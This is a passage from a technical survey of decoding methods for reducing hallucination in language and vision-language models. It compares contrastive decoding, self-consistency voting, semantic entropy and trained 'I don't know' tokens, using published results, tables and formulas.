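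For VCD, the 95% confidence interval of the AUC runs from 0.49 to 0.55, which includes the chance value of 0.5, so there was no sign that the correction targets hallucinations. The correction pushed 96.5% of the hallucinated answers further toward "yes". A shift of +3.32 multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 28. The test could detect a real effect, because an artificial correction designed to target absent objects reached an AUC of 0.885.

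The model has the information such a correction would need. From layer 8 of 32 onward, a simple classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the object was present. It could also do this, less accurately, when the picture was noisy. If the runs with the original and noisy pictures both contain this information, subtraction removes part of it.

The evidence against the other two methods, instruction contrast and SID, is weaker. Bendre and colleagues conclude that none of the methods targets hallucination, but the AUCs for these two are clearly above chance. They dismiss these results partly because whether the object was absent explains less than 3% of the variation in the shift. But hallucinated answers made up only 7% of the sample, which keeps this percentage low even for a moderately useful signal.

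A second control tests whether that signal improves the answers. Adding the same constant, 0.86, to the "yes" logit on every question raised accuracy from 85.5% with greedy decoding to 86.9%. SID reached 85.9%, and the other two methods each scored 85.0%. A constant contains no information about any picture, so beating greedy decoding on POPE is not evidence of better vision. A fairer test of SID would also tune a constant for its contrastive scores, because SID's average push toward "yes" may hide some of its benefit.

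### Captions without the contrast

Bendre and colleagues also had three models describe 500 photos. They sampled with and without contrast, and added a condition that kept the plausibility constraint but removed the contrast. The table gives the share of captions that mentioned an absent object:

| Decoding rule | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
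| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Constraint alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding did best with every model. With the two newer models, the constraint alone beat both contrastive methods, which included the same constraint, so adding the contrast seems to have made the captions worse. With LLaVA, SID did slightly better than the constraint alone. The comparison does not include how many of the objects in each photo the captions mentioned, so some methods may have made fewer errors by describing less.

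The researchers then replaced the contrast with random noise of a similar size and kept the constraint. With LLaVA, 51.4% of captions had an error when noise replaced VCD's contrast, and 51.5% when it replaced SID's. Because the noise was small, these runs were close to sampling under the constraint alone and gave similar results. They show that VCD's contrast was worse than no information, but they add little evidence against SID.

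The study also measured how the methods changed the scores of individual object names. Among names that appeared in the captions, all three methods raised the scores of absent objects more often than they lowered them. But this sample is biased, because a name is more likely to appear if its score has risen. Bendre and colleagues largely avoided this problem by also measuring the ten highest-scoring candidates at each step. Among these candidates, SID raised the scores of real objects more than those of absent ones in all three models. In LLaVA, the average change was +0.51 for real objects and −0.19 for absent ones. This difference matters more than whether the scores of absent objects rise, because raising every candidate's score equally would not affect which one is chosen.

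### A benchmark for the correction itself

*CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) measures this difference. Its benchmark gives the model a photo and five object names, only one of which is correct, and records the logits before any constraint applies. The correction is the adjustment to the correct name minus the average adjustment to the four wrong ones. In the beach example, it would be 2.0.

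They also tested AvisC, whose reference prediction keeps only the image tokens that receive unusually high attention. The results for LLaVA-1.5 7B on 2,000 photos were:

| Method | Mean correction | Photos with a positive correction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | – | – | 71.1% |
| VCD | −0.03 | 41.6% | 69.2% |
| Instruction | +0.39 | 93.6% | 77.5% |
| SID | +1.28 | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| AvisC | +3.25 | 98.3% | 83.1% |

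The VCD result agrees with the July study, but the other results contradict that study's broader claim that contrast carries no useful signal. SID and AvisC also had positive mean corrections in three other models. Instruction contrast was less dependable. In InstructBLIP 13B, its correction was positive for only 5.6% of photos, and accuracy fell from 21.8% to 12.8%.

However, a correction can be positive without fixing an error. If the reference gave all five names the same logit, contrast with $\alpha = 1$ would double every difference between logits, just as sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would. The correction would be positive whenever the model already favored the right name. Random sampling would become more accurate, but greedy decoding would give the same answers. *CONCOR* has no greedy baseline, so some of its accuracy gains may come from reduced randomness.

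A comparison with the July study supports this concern. On the MSCOCO questions in POPE, AvisC recognized 76.0% of present objects and wrongly accepted 7.0% of absent ones, better than sampling on both measures (74.4% and 8.1%). But greedy decoding did better still in the July study, recognizing 76.7% and wrongly accepting only 5.7% with the same model and number of questions.

Correcting single names better did not always improve captions either. On AMBER, another captioning test, 46.4% of captions contained a hallucination with sampling, 39.0% with SID and 48.0% with AvisC. Chen and colleagues attribute part of AvisC's poor result to the wording earlier in its captions. When they put the start of an AvisC caption before an ordinary continuation, the hallucination rate in the continuation rose from 21.3% to 23.3%.

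### Contrast only where the model hesitates

Supporters of contrastive decoding have mostly responded by refining it. *Mask What Matters* (2026) proposes aligning the degraded picture with the objects in it. An August 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues still describes contrastive decoding as effective against object hallucination. In *HTDC*, Liu (2026) accepts that contrast at every token can do damage and applies it only when the model's preference fluctuates between layers. On MME, this happened at 5.3% of steps, so generation took 17% longer, compared with 178% longer for VCD. HTDC uses two references, one with a degraded picture and one without the content of the question.

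Liu also reports recall, the share of the objects in a photo that the caption mentions:

| Model and method | Captions with an absent object | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, ordinary | 18.2% | 61.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, VCD | 12.2% | 26.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, HTDC | 11.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL, ordinary | 21.6% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-VL, VCD | 9.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-VL, HTDC | 4.4% | 39.4% |

With LLaVA, VCD reduced the number of faulty captions by leaving out most of the objects. Of the objects its captions mentioned, 14.3% were not in the image, up from 6.2%. The Qwen3-VL result is the best evidence for VCD, since errors fell by more than half with little loss of recall. But Liu does not say whether the ordinary captions came from greedy decoding, and does not test the constraint alone.

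HTDC's results give little support to the idea of contrasting pictures. Removing the degraded picture left LLaVA's error rate at 11.6% and its recall almost unchanged, although Liu calls that picture indispensable for captions. Removing the other reference, a run without the question's content, returned the error rate to 18.2%, so the whole improvement in captions came from that run.

### What applies to text-only methods

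Contrastive decoding can push a text model toward or away from "I don't know", just as it can push an image model toward "yes". Text experiments could therefore use the same control by adding a constant to the logits of abstaining tokens. If this changed coverage and risk as much as DoLa does, DoLa's contrast would only be changing how readily the model answers.

The objection about the constraint applies less widely. Under greedy decoding, the constraint alone changes nothing because the top token always passes it. It therefore cannot by itself explain why DoLa's generated answers differ from greedy ones, though it may account for some of DoLa's multiple-choice gains. Context-aware decoding has no such constraint, and its large gains on altered documents were over greedy decoding.

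The AUC of 0.523 describes the effect of a noisy picture on one model. It does not carry over to methods that contrast with an early layer or a missing document, because those produce different errors. M3ID is the closest image method to context-aware decoding. It contrasts predictions with and without the picture, according to *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), but neither the July study nor *CONCOR* tested it. In both studies, the model was also given a picture that contains the answer, so the results reveal little about questions such as an obscure person's birthday, where both predictions may lack the fact.

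## Sampling several answers and keeping what they agree on

A system can randomly sample several answers to the same question from a model and compare them. Facts the model learned well tend to appear in most samples, while guesses tend to vary. Some methods use this difference to choose an answer, and others use it to estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong.

### Why guesses vary and known facts recur

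If a model gives answer $a$ the probability $q(a)$, two independent samples agree with probability

$$\sum_a q(a)^2$$

The probability that two independently sampled answers agree is 0.82 if the model puts 90% on one answer and 10% on another, but only 1/365 if it spreads the probability evenly over 365 dates. Comparing samples requires a temperature above 0, because greedy decoding gives the same answer each time, whether that answer is a fact or a guess.

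Here are two made-up cases with ten samples each:

| | An obscure person's birthday | The capital of Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | Ten different dates | Nine "Sydney", one "Canberra" |
| Largest share | 10% | 90% |
| Entropy over the answers | 3.32 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Most common answer | Ten-way tie | Sydney |

The disagreement in the first case reveals a guess, but the agreement in the second shows only that the model is very likely to answer Sydney, a common misconception. The right answer appeared once, so voting discards it. Drawing 100 samples would not help, since about 90 of them would name Sydney.

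### Majority voting

The best-known method of this kind is self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced for reasoning problems. The model writes several solutions, the system extracts the final answer from each, and the most common answer wins:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

The winning answer needs more votes than any other, but doesn't need more than half. Ties can happen even in large votes. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found ties in 7.5% of 50-sample votes on AIME, a mathematics competition.

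Unlike exact search, a vote does not penalize an answer for having several phrasings, because it counts them together.

Whether voting helps depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 40%. A large vote is almost always right if the other 60% is scattered over many wrong answers, but if one wrong answer has the whole 60%, the vote is almost always wrong and a single sample would be better. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes this effect on hard science questions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that it occurred on 57% and 66% of the questions for the two models tested. These percentages don't measure lost accuracy, because a question on which the chance of a right answer falls from 2% to zero counts as much as one on which it falls from 45% to zero.

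Voting alone also returns an answer no matter how weak the agreement is. In the birthday case, a system that breaks ties at random outputs one of the ten dates. The system needs an extra rule, such as a minimum share of the votes, to withhold that date.

An abstention can win the vote, though, if the system counts it as an answer. In the earlier birthday example, where "I don't know" had a probability of 30%, it would win a vote among ten samples more than 80% of the time, because the sampled dates rarely match. If the system counts only specific answers, or if the model never abstains, the vote produces a date.

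Althoubi found no benefit from giving confident samples more weight in the vote. None of 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark beat plain voting after a correction for the number of tests, and the weights changed the winning answer in only 1.5% of cases. Stopping early works better. In a simulation in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), a system that stopped sampling once it reached a consensus needed about 20 samples instead of 50 and made no more errors.

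### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Exact counting fails when answers are similar but not identical. Minimum Bayes risk decoding instead picks the sample that is, on average, most similar to all the samples:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_N\}} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u(y, y_i)$$

The function $u$ measures similarity, for instance by word overlap. If $u$ is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, the rule is the same as majority voting. "Risk" here means expected loss, not the share of given answers that are wrong.

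Suppose five samples give a date of birth as 4 May 1921, 6 May 1921, 9 May 1921, 2 June 1930 and 2 June 1930. A vote picks 2 June 1930, which appears twice. Let $u$ be the share of day, month and year on which two dates agree. The June date then scores (1 + 1)/5 = 0.40, while each May date scores (1 + 2/3 + 2/3)/5 = 0.47. The rule therefore picks a date in May 1921, where most of the samples fall. But the three May dates tie, so the day is still a guess, and the output doesn't show that the year has more support than the day.

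### Keeping recurring claims in long answers

Two biographies of the same person almost never match as wholes, so methods for long answers compare individual claims. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Integrative Decoding*, write the support for a claim $s$ as its average over the sampled answers $r_1, \dots, r_k$:

$$f(s) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} P(\text{consistent} \mid s, r_j)$$

A claim that three of four samples clearly support, and the fourth does not, scores 0.75.

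Fine-grained self-consistency applies this idea through prompts. The model receives all the samples, extracts the parts they have in common and writes a new answer from them, which tends to be short. Cheng and colleagues tested it on LongFact, which asks for detailed descriptions that often exceed a thousand tokens. With Llama 3 8B, the share of correct facts rose from 90.0% to 92.5%. But judging from these figures, the number of correct facts per answer fell from roughly 90 to 60 and the number of false ones from about 10 to 5, so the method removed about six true facts for each false one. A claim that appears in only one sample may still be true, since the other samples may mention different details.

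Integrative decoding, which Cheng and colleagues propose, never compares claims explicitly. It works as follows:

1. Sample several answers to the question, at a temperature of 0.7.
2. Build a separate prompt for each sample, containing the question, that sampled answer, and the question again with an instruction to answer it once more.
3. Run all the prompts in parallel and compute a next-token distribution for each.
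4. Add up the log-probabilities that the prompts give to each token, and choose the token with the highest total.
5. Append this token to every prompt and repeat from step 3 until the answer ends.

With $x$ for the question, the choice at step $t$ is

$$\hat y_t = \arg\max_{w} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P(w \mid x, r_j, x, \hat y_{<t})$$

Suppose two sampled answers give Oxford as the place where a scientist studied, and a third gives Leeds. The two prompts containing the Oxford answers might each assign "Oxford" a probability of 0.7 and "Leeds" 0.2, and the third prompt might assign them 0.4 and 0.5. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so "Oxford" scores 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.196 and "Leeds" scores 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.020. Cheng and colleagues describe this as somewhat like the opposite of contrastive decoding, since it adds predictions instead of subtracting them. A single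 prompt can also block a token by giving it a probability near zero.

They compared the method with greedy decoding on six models. The TruthfulQA column gives a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness. In Biographies, the model is asked to list five achievements of a computer scientist, and the score is the share that are correct. The LongFact score combines the share of facts that are correct with the number of correct facts.

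| Model | TruthfulQA | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48.9 → 55.3 | 16.2 → 17.3 | 80.5 → 82.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.6 → 62.8 | 26.6 → 42.0 | 78.8 → 83.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.7 → 78.4 | 18.6 → 22.6 | 72.2 → 77.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 54.7 → 59.4 | 29.1 → 35.5 | 69.1 → 74.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.1 → 76.3 | 37.2 → 52.4 | 71.9 → 80.4 |
| GLM-4 9B | 57.2 → 64.5 | 28.7 → 36.2 | 72.5 → 75.9 |

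The gains are 3.7 to 11.2 points on TruthfulQA, 1.1 to 15.4 on Biographies and 1.6 to 8.5 on LongFact. The comparison is fairer than many because the baseline is greedy decoding and, for TruthfulQA and Biographies, the experimenters chose the number of samples using separate validation questions.

Only some of the gains reflect fewer errors. On LongFact, the share of correct facts rose by only 0.6 to 2.2 points, and most of the improvement came from including more correct facts. On Biographies, Llama 3 did become more accurate, with the number of correct achievements rising from 1.28 to 2.00 while the total stayed almost the same. Still, between 48% and 83% of the achievements were wrong, depending on the model. Combining predictions produces an output even if every sample contains a different invention.

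The improvement on TruthfulQA is harder to explain by agreement between samples, because that test targets misconceptions, which samples tend to share. Each prompt also includes an earlier attempt and an instruction to try again, and this alone may correct some errors.

With four samples, integrative decoding took about 11 times as long per token as greedy decoding, compared with 19 times for fine-grained self-consistency. The LongFact results used 16 samples. Integrative decoding also needs the full next-token distributions, so in practice it requires an open-weight model.

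### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures disagreement instead of choosing an answer. It is the entropy over meanings that Farquhar and colleagues used to detect confabulation. The system draws $N$ samples, sorts them into groups $C_1, \dots, C_K$ with the same meaning, and computes

$$SE = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(C_k)\log_2 p(C_k), \qquad p(C_k) = \frac{|C_k|}{N}$$

The usual procedure sorts the answers into groups one at a time. A second model checks whether the new answer and a group's representative answer imply each other. If they do, the new answer joins that group. If it fits no group, it starts a new one. The check has to work in both directions because "4 May 1921" implies "May 1921", but not the reverse.

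Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, illustrate the measure with the capital of Canada:

| Sampled answers | Groups | Entropy over wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver", "The answer is Toronto" | 2, 1, 1 | 2.00 bits | 1.50 bits |
| "Ottawa", "Ottawa is the capital", "It's Ottawa" | 3 | 1.58 bits | 0 bits |

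Entropy over wordings hardly distinguishes the two sets, but semantic entropy separates them clearly.

Recent tests give mixed results on whether semantic entropy predicts errors as well as Farquhar and colleagues' average of 0.790 suggested (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reported scores from 0.65 to 0.88 for small models, highest on trivia and lowest on medical questions. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 detectors and measured averages of only 0.59 to 0.66 for semantic entropy on question answering, using five samples. A simpler score based on the token probabilities of a single answer reached 0.67 to 0.76 on the same questions, so the extra samples gave no advantage there.

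The newest model in these tests, GPT-5.4, gave the weakest results. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested it on seven data sets and obtained scores between 0.48 and 0.62. Across the models in their study, all the samples fell into a single group for 39% to 99% of the hallucinated answers, depending on the data set. The entropy is then zero, as it is for a fact that the model reliably knows.

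Part of this failure probably comes from the grouping. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning), and two financial summaries that differ in one figure have very similar embeddings. A measure that used the similarities directly, without grouping, scored 0.75 on those summaries, compared with 0.49 for semantic entropy, so the samples contained useful differences that were lost in the grouping. Another measure, derived from minimum Bayes risk, multiplies an answer's negative log-probability by its average dissimilarity to the other samples. It beat semantic entropy on all seven data sets, with scores from 0.58 to 0.77.

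### When every sample repeats the same error

Better grouping cannot help when the samples all give the same wrong answer. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 random samples all have the same meaning as the greedy answer. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 at separating right answers from errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 at separating them from self-consistent errors. Scores below chance follow almost directly from the definition, because self-consistent errors have nearly the lowest possible entropy, while the samples for some right answers vary. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones, so agreement may detect a smaller share of the remaining errors as models improve.

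To test how far a system can rely on agreement, Ding had GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, answer four-option science questions 50 times each. For 77% of the questions, at least 80% of the samples agreed, but 48% of these majority answers were wrong, compared with 52% without any selection. Answering only when agreement was this high would therefore have lowered coverage to 77% and reduced risk by only 4 percentage points. Agreement was more useful for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini with step-by-step reasoning, where the same rule would have lowered risk from 42% to 28% at 59% coverage.

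Some of the agreement reflected an option's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same across orders on only 56% of the questions.

Reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more likely to match. Althoubi switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off without changing their weights, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. The rate was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, rising from 38% to 51% for the 8B model on one set of mathematics problems. It also rose when the comparison included only problems that both modes often got wrong. But reasoning reduced the share of problems on which most samples were wrong, from 37% to 14% on average, so the models became more accurate overall even though their remaining errors were harder to correct by majority vote.

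Much of this repetition seems to come from a model's stable tendency to give one particular wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues used some runs to estimate which wrong answers a model tends to give to each question, then simulated independent votes to predict the agreement in another run. For five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement on wrong answers, so extra samples only measure the same tendency more precisely. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% on the science questions and 59% to 78% on AIME. The GPT-4.1 data came from many people who wrote their own prompts, which may explain the lower percentages.

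Training can make a model vary some of the errors it would otherwise repeat in every sample. In the diversity study, Li and colleagues found that about 12% of Llama 3 8B's hallucinations on one data set were identical in all ten samples. They fine-tuned models on several phrasings of each correct answer, which raised semantic entropy's score for Qwen2.5 7B on trivia from 0.73 to as much as 0.84. Ordinary fine-tuning on single answers raised it to 0.80, so most of the gain did not depend on varied phrasing.

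Abdeen, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models using Diversion Decoding*, test the preference directly. They generate a greedy answer, then ask again while blocking any word that would lead back to it. When they blocked "Paris" as the capital of France, the model kept returning to it in other forms, even "Par-ee". When asked for the last US state to reintroduce alcohol after Prohibition, the model switched from Mississippi to Utah after two blocks. Mississippi is correct, so the example shows that resistance to blocking measures confidence rather than truth. The model would presumably return to a firmly learned misconception as persistently as it did to "Paris".

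Asking a different model provides evidence that can't be obtained by sampling the same one again, but only if the two make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5 14B repeated the same wrong answer across samples, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Adding a second model's internal activations to a classifier that detects these errors raised its detection score for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions from 0.79 to 0.87.

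*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a far higher overlap: models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 87% covers only models that were wrong and had a short list of options, while the 9.6% also counts questions that the second model answered correctly. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the legal questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

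## Making "I don't know" a candidate during decoding

A decoding rule can raise the score of "I don't know" before the model gives an answer. Comparing samples reveals a guess only after the model has answered several times.

### Adding a constant

The simplest way is to add a constant $b$ to the logit of every token that typically opens an abstention, such as "I" or "Unfortunately". This lowers the commit-abstain margin, the gap between the best answering logit and the best abstaining one, by the same amount:

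$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = \Delta - b$$

In the birthday example the margin is 0.85, so greedy decoding abstains with any constant above that. With random sampling, the guess rate falls gradually as the constant increases. A constant of 2 divides the odds of answering by about 7.4, which lowers the guess rate from 70% to 24%. The system should add the constant only at the first token, because raising the score for "I" mid-sentence would put stray words into an answer.

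The constant is the same for every question. Suppose the model knows where a scientist was born but has a margin of 0.5 on that question. A constant of 1 stops the birthday guess but also blocks this correct answer. The model would still answer the unanswerable question on which Nguyen and colleagues measured a margin of 3.25. A constant large enough to prevent that would also block the answer to every answerable question with a smaller margin.

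Under greedy decoding, the constant is therefore a single threshold on the margin. It cannot separate answerable from unanswerable questions any better than the margin does, but it requires almost no extra computation, so it is a useful baseline for more elaborate methods.

### Blending in an abstaining prediction

A more useful adjustment would grow only when the model lacks the answer. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *When to Speak, When to Abstain*, propose one for questions that come with a document, called contrastive decoding with abstention (CDA). At each token, the model makes three predictions. The memory prediction uses only the question, the document prediction uses the document and the question, and the abstaining prediction adds an explicit instruction about abstaining. CDA then averages their logits:

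$$z = w_{\text{mem}}\, z_{\text{mem}} + w_{\text{doc}}\, z_{\text{doc}} + (1 - w_{\text{mem}} - w_{\text{doc}})\, z_{\text{abs}}$$

Despite its name, the method subtracts nothing, since no weight is negative and the three add up to 1.

The weights depend on how much the real question and document reduce the model's uncertainty. For each source, CDA computes the entropy $H$ of the prediction and the entropy $\bar H$ of a "null" prediction, made from the same prompt with placeholders instead of the question and document. The confidence in a source and its weight are

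$$r = \frac{\max(\bar H - H,\, 0)}{\bar H}, \qquad w_{\text{mem}} = \frac{r_{\text{mem}}^2}{r_{\text{mem}} + r_{\text{doc}}}, \qquad w_{\text{doc}} = \frac{r_{\text{doc}}^2}{r_{\text{mem}} + r_{\text{doc}}}$$

(The published formula has $H$ and $\bar H$ the other way round. That would give a confident source no weight, so the version here follows the accompanying description.) With made-up confidences, the weights are:

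| Where the answer is | $r_{\text{mem}}$ | $r_{\text{doc}}$ | Memory | Document | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and document | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Document only | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

A second version, CDA-M, smooths the weights by taking 70% of the previous token's weight and 30% of the new one. In one case, basic CDA correctly began a name with "International Bank" from memory, but then switched to an irrelevant passage and continued "for Reconstruction and Development", a switch that CDA-M avoided.

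### How often CDA withholds good answers

To test the method, Kim and colleagues sorted questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA by whether each model knew the answer. A model counted as knowing the answer if at least eight of ten sampled answers were correct, and as not knowing it if none were. They dropped the questions in between. They then paired each remaining question with a passage that supports the answer and, separately, with a similar passage that does not. This gives four equally common scenarios, in which the answer is in both the model's memory and the passage, only in memory, only in the passage, or in neither. The model should abstain only in the last scenario, which makes up a quarter of the inputs.

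The figures in the table are derived from the published scores for Llama 3 8B Instruct on Natural Questions. The paper's "coverage" column appears to count correct answers plus correct abstentions, so the table uses the usual definition of coverage instead.

| Method | Correct answers | Answerable inputs withheld | Unanswerable inputs withheld | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document prompt | 50.0% | 1% | 1% | 99% | 49.7% |
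| Memory and document blended, no abstaining prediction | 62.4% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 37.5% |
| Abstaining prompt alone | 38.4% | 38% | 76% | 52% | 26.7% |
| Document prompt with entropy threshold | 45.2% | 24% | 63% | 66% | 31.5% |
| Most certain of the three prompts | 49.0% | 23% | 64% | 66% | 26.3% |
| CDA-M | 53.2% | 19% | 61% | 70% | 24.5% |

CDA-M has the lowest risk here and the highest coverage of the methods that abstain. Compared with the blend that never abstains, it gives about 9 fewer correct answers and about 20 fewer wrong ones per 100 inputs. It is still far from reliable. Across the four models (Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B and 13B, and Mistral 7B) and three question sets, it abstained on about 4% to 19% of answerable inputs and answered 33% to 69% of unanswerable ones.

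The abstaining prediction may not account for all of the improvement, because the entropy threshold in the comparison applies to answers from the document prompt, which are much less accurate than those from the blend. A fairer baseline would blend memory and document, then withhold the least certain answers until coverage fell to 70%.

A test meant to show the value of the null predictions is also hard to interpret. When Kim and colleagues used the raw entropies as confidences, correct answers under basic CDA fell from 52.3% to 38.0%. But raw entropy is low when a source's prediction is confident, so this change gives less weight to the sources with the most confident predictions. The result nearly matches that of the abstaining prompt alone.

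CDA's advantage shrank when a search tool supplied the passages. On the sorted questions, Llama 3's combined reliability score was 63.7 with CDA-M and 59.6 with the most certain of the three prompts. On Natural Questions with the search tool, the scores were 54.3 and 53.7. One likely reason is that real questions include some the model only half knows, which the researchers had dropped from the sorted set. Generation with CDA took about 2.4 to 2.75 times as long as with the document prompt.

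The weights measure the model's confidence, and as Huang points out, a high weight does not mean that a source is true. Kim and colleagues assumed that every document was correct. If the wedding article from the earlier example makes the model confident of the wrong date, CDA gives the article a large weight and leaves little weight for abstention.

### Training a token that means "I don't know"

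Ordinary abstentions begin with words that also have other uses. "I" can open "I think it was in March" as easily as "I don't know". Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, therefore added a new token to the vocabulary whose only meaning is that the model lacks the answer. They trained existing models on ordinary text for longer, up to a billion tokens for Mistral 7B, and changed the target whenever the model's top prediction was wrong. Instead of asking for 100% on the correct token, the new target moves a share $\lambda$ to the "I don't know" (IDK) token:

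$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{p(\text{correct token})}{\max_w p(w)}\right)$$

If the text is "Paris is the capital of" and the model gives "Germany" 60% and "France" 30%, $\lambda$ is 0.25 and the target becomes 75% "France" and 25% IDK. When the top prediction is right, $\lambda$ is zero and an extra penalty discourages the model from putting any probability on the IDK token. Without this penalty and the factor of one half, the models learned to predict IDK almost all the time.

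Cohen and colleagues call $\lambda$ an uncertainty factor, but it is largest when the model is confidently wrong. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 possible birthdays, the correct date is as probable as any other, so $\lambda$ is zero and training lowers the IDK token's probability. Real distributions are rarely that flat, so unknown birthdays still give the token some training signal. The token also receives a signal when the text is just worded differently than the model expected. Cohen and colleagues suggest restricting the training to names and other factual tokens.

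Their results for Mistral 7B imply the coverage and risk below on two sets of factual questions rewritten as sentences to complete. The agreement rule answers only if more than half of several samples mean the same thing.

| Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA risk | PopQA coverage | PopQA risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 48.0% | 100% | 64.5% |
| First-token probability threshold | 58% | 29.6% | 32% | 35.4% |
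| Agreement among samples | 77% | 31.5% | 30% | 31.3% |
| IDK token | 72% | 27.5% | 26% | 21.9% |

The three abstaining methods are easiest to compare on PopQA, because each answered about 20.5% of the questions correctly. The IDK model gave about 6 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 9 for the agreement rule and 11 for the threshold. All three answered far fewer questions correctly than the original model, which got 35.5% right. On TriviaQA, however, the IDK model answered as many questions correctly as the original. More training on the same text without the new token left accuracy almost unchanged, so newly learned facts do not explain why the IDK model gave fewer wrong answers.

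The method failed on the two smallest models, with 70 million and 160 million parameters. The new token started with a probability so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the training updates enormous. At the worst point, none of the 160-million-parameter model's predictions were correct.

### Using a reject token as a penalty

A trained token can also influence which answer the model gives without appearing in the text. *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization* (Cao, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses a learned probability of rejection to penalize doubtful candidate summaries. Seal, a method from *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), applies a similar idea to question answering.

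Seal trains a reject token with the same formula for $\lambda$, but during fine-tuning on questions and answers. Some of those answers are facts the model did not learn in pretraining, and forcing it to reproduce them can teach it to make things up. The reject token gives it another way to reduce the training loss. During decoding, beam search looks for the answer $y$ with the highest score:

$$\log P(y \mid x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log\frac{1}{1 - p_t(\text{reject})}$$

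The penalty is an average over the answer's length, so it can be weak. If one token in a ten-token sentence has a reject probability of 0.5 and the other nine have zero, the penalty is about 0.07. A competing sentence with zero reject probability throughout wins only if its probability is no more than about 7% lower.

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B, Seal raised accuracy from 64.1% to 66.5% on TriviaQA and from 32.3% to 39.0% on PopQA. It also raised the share of supported statements in biographies from 25.0% to 29.8%, which is still below the model's 33.1% before fine-tuning. Judging from the figures, Seal added about four supported statements per biography, while the number of unsupported ones stayed at about 42.

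Seal used a beam of width 8 in these comparisons, while the other methods used greedy decoding, so the wider search may account for some of the gain. Seal's decoding rule also does not withhold answers. If every date for a birthday has the same reject probability, they all receive the same penalty, and the model still outputs a date.

### Does training teach a model when to abstain?

A model trained to abstain can have lower risk because its answers are better, even if it is no better at choosing when to abstain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, separated these two effects for TruthRL, a training method that scores correct answers 1, abstentions 0 and errors −1. They compared the model before and after this training, using semantic entropy to withhold enough answers to equalize coverage.

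The original model would have been wrong on 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined and on 84.6% of those where semantic entropy withheld the answer. So on average, TruthRL was no better than semantic entropy at choosing which questions to decline. Its remaining advantage came from answering more questions correctly.

Training also sets how often a model abstains. Retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstention barely changed its coverage. The abstention rate should be easier to adjust with a dedicated token, because a developer can add a constant to the token's logit.

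### Output formats that remove the option

Software often requires a model to answer in a fixed format, such as JSON, which stores text in named fields. A system can guarantee valid output with constrained decoding, which removes every token that the format forbids. As with a sampling cut-off, it then divides the remaining probabilities by their total, $\alpha$.

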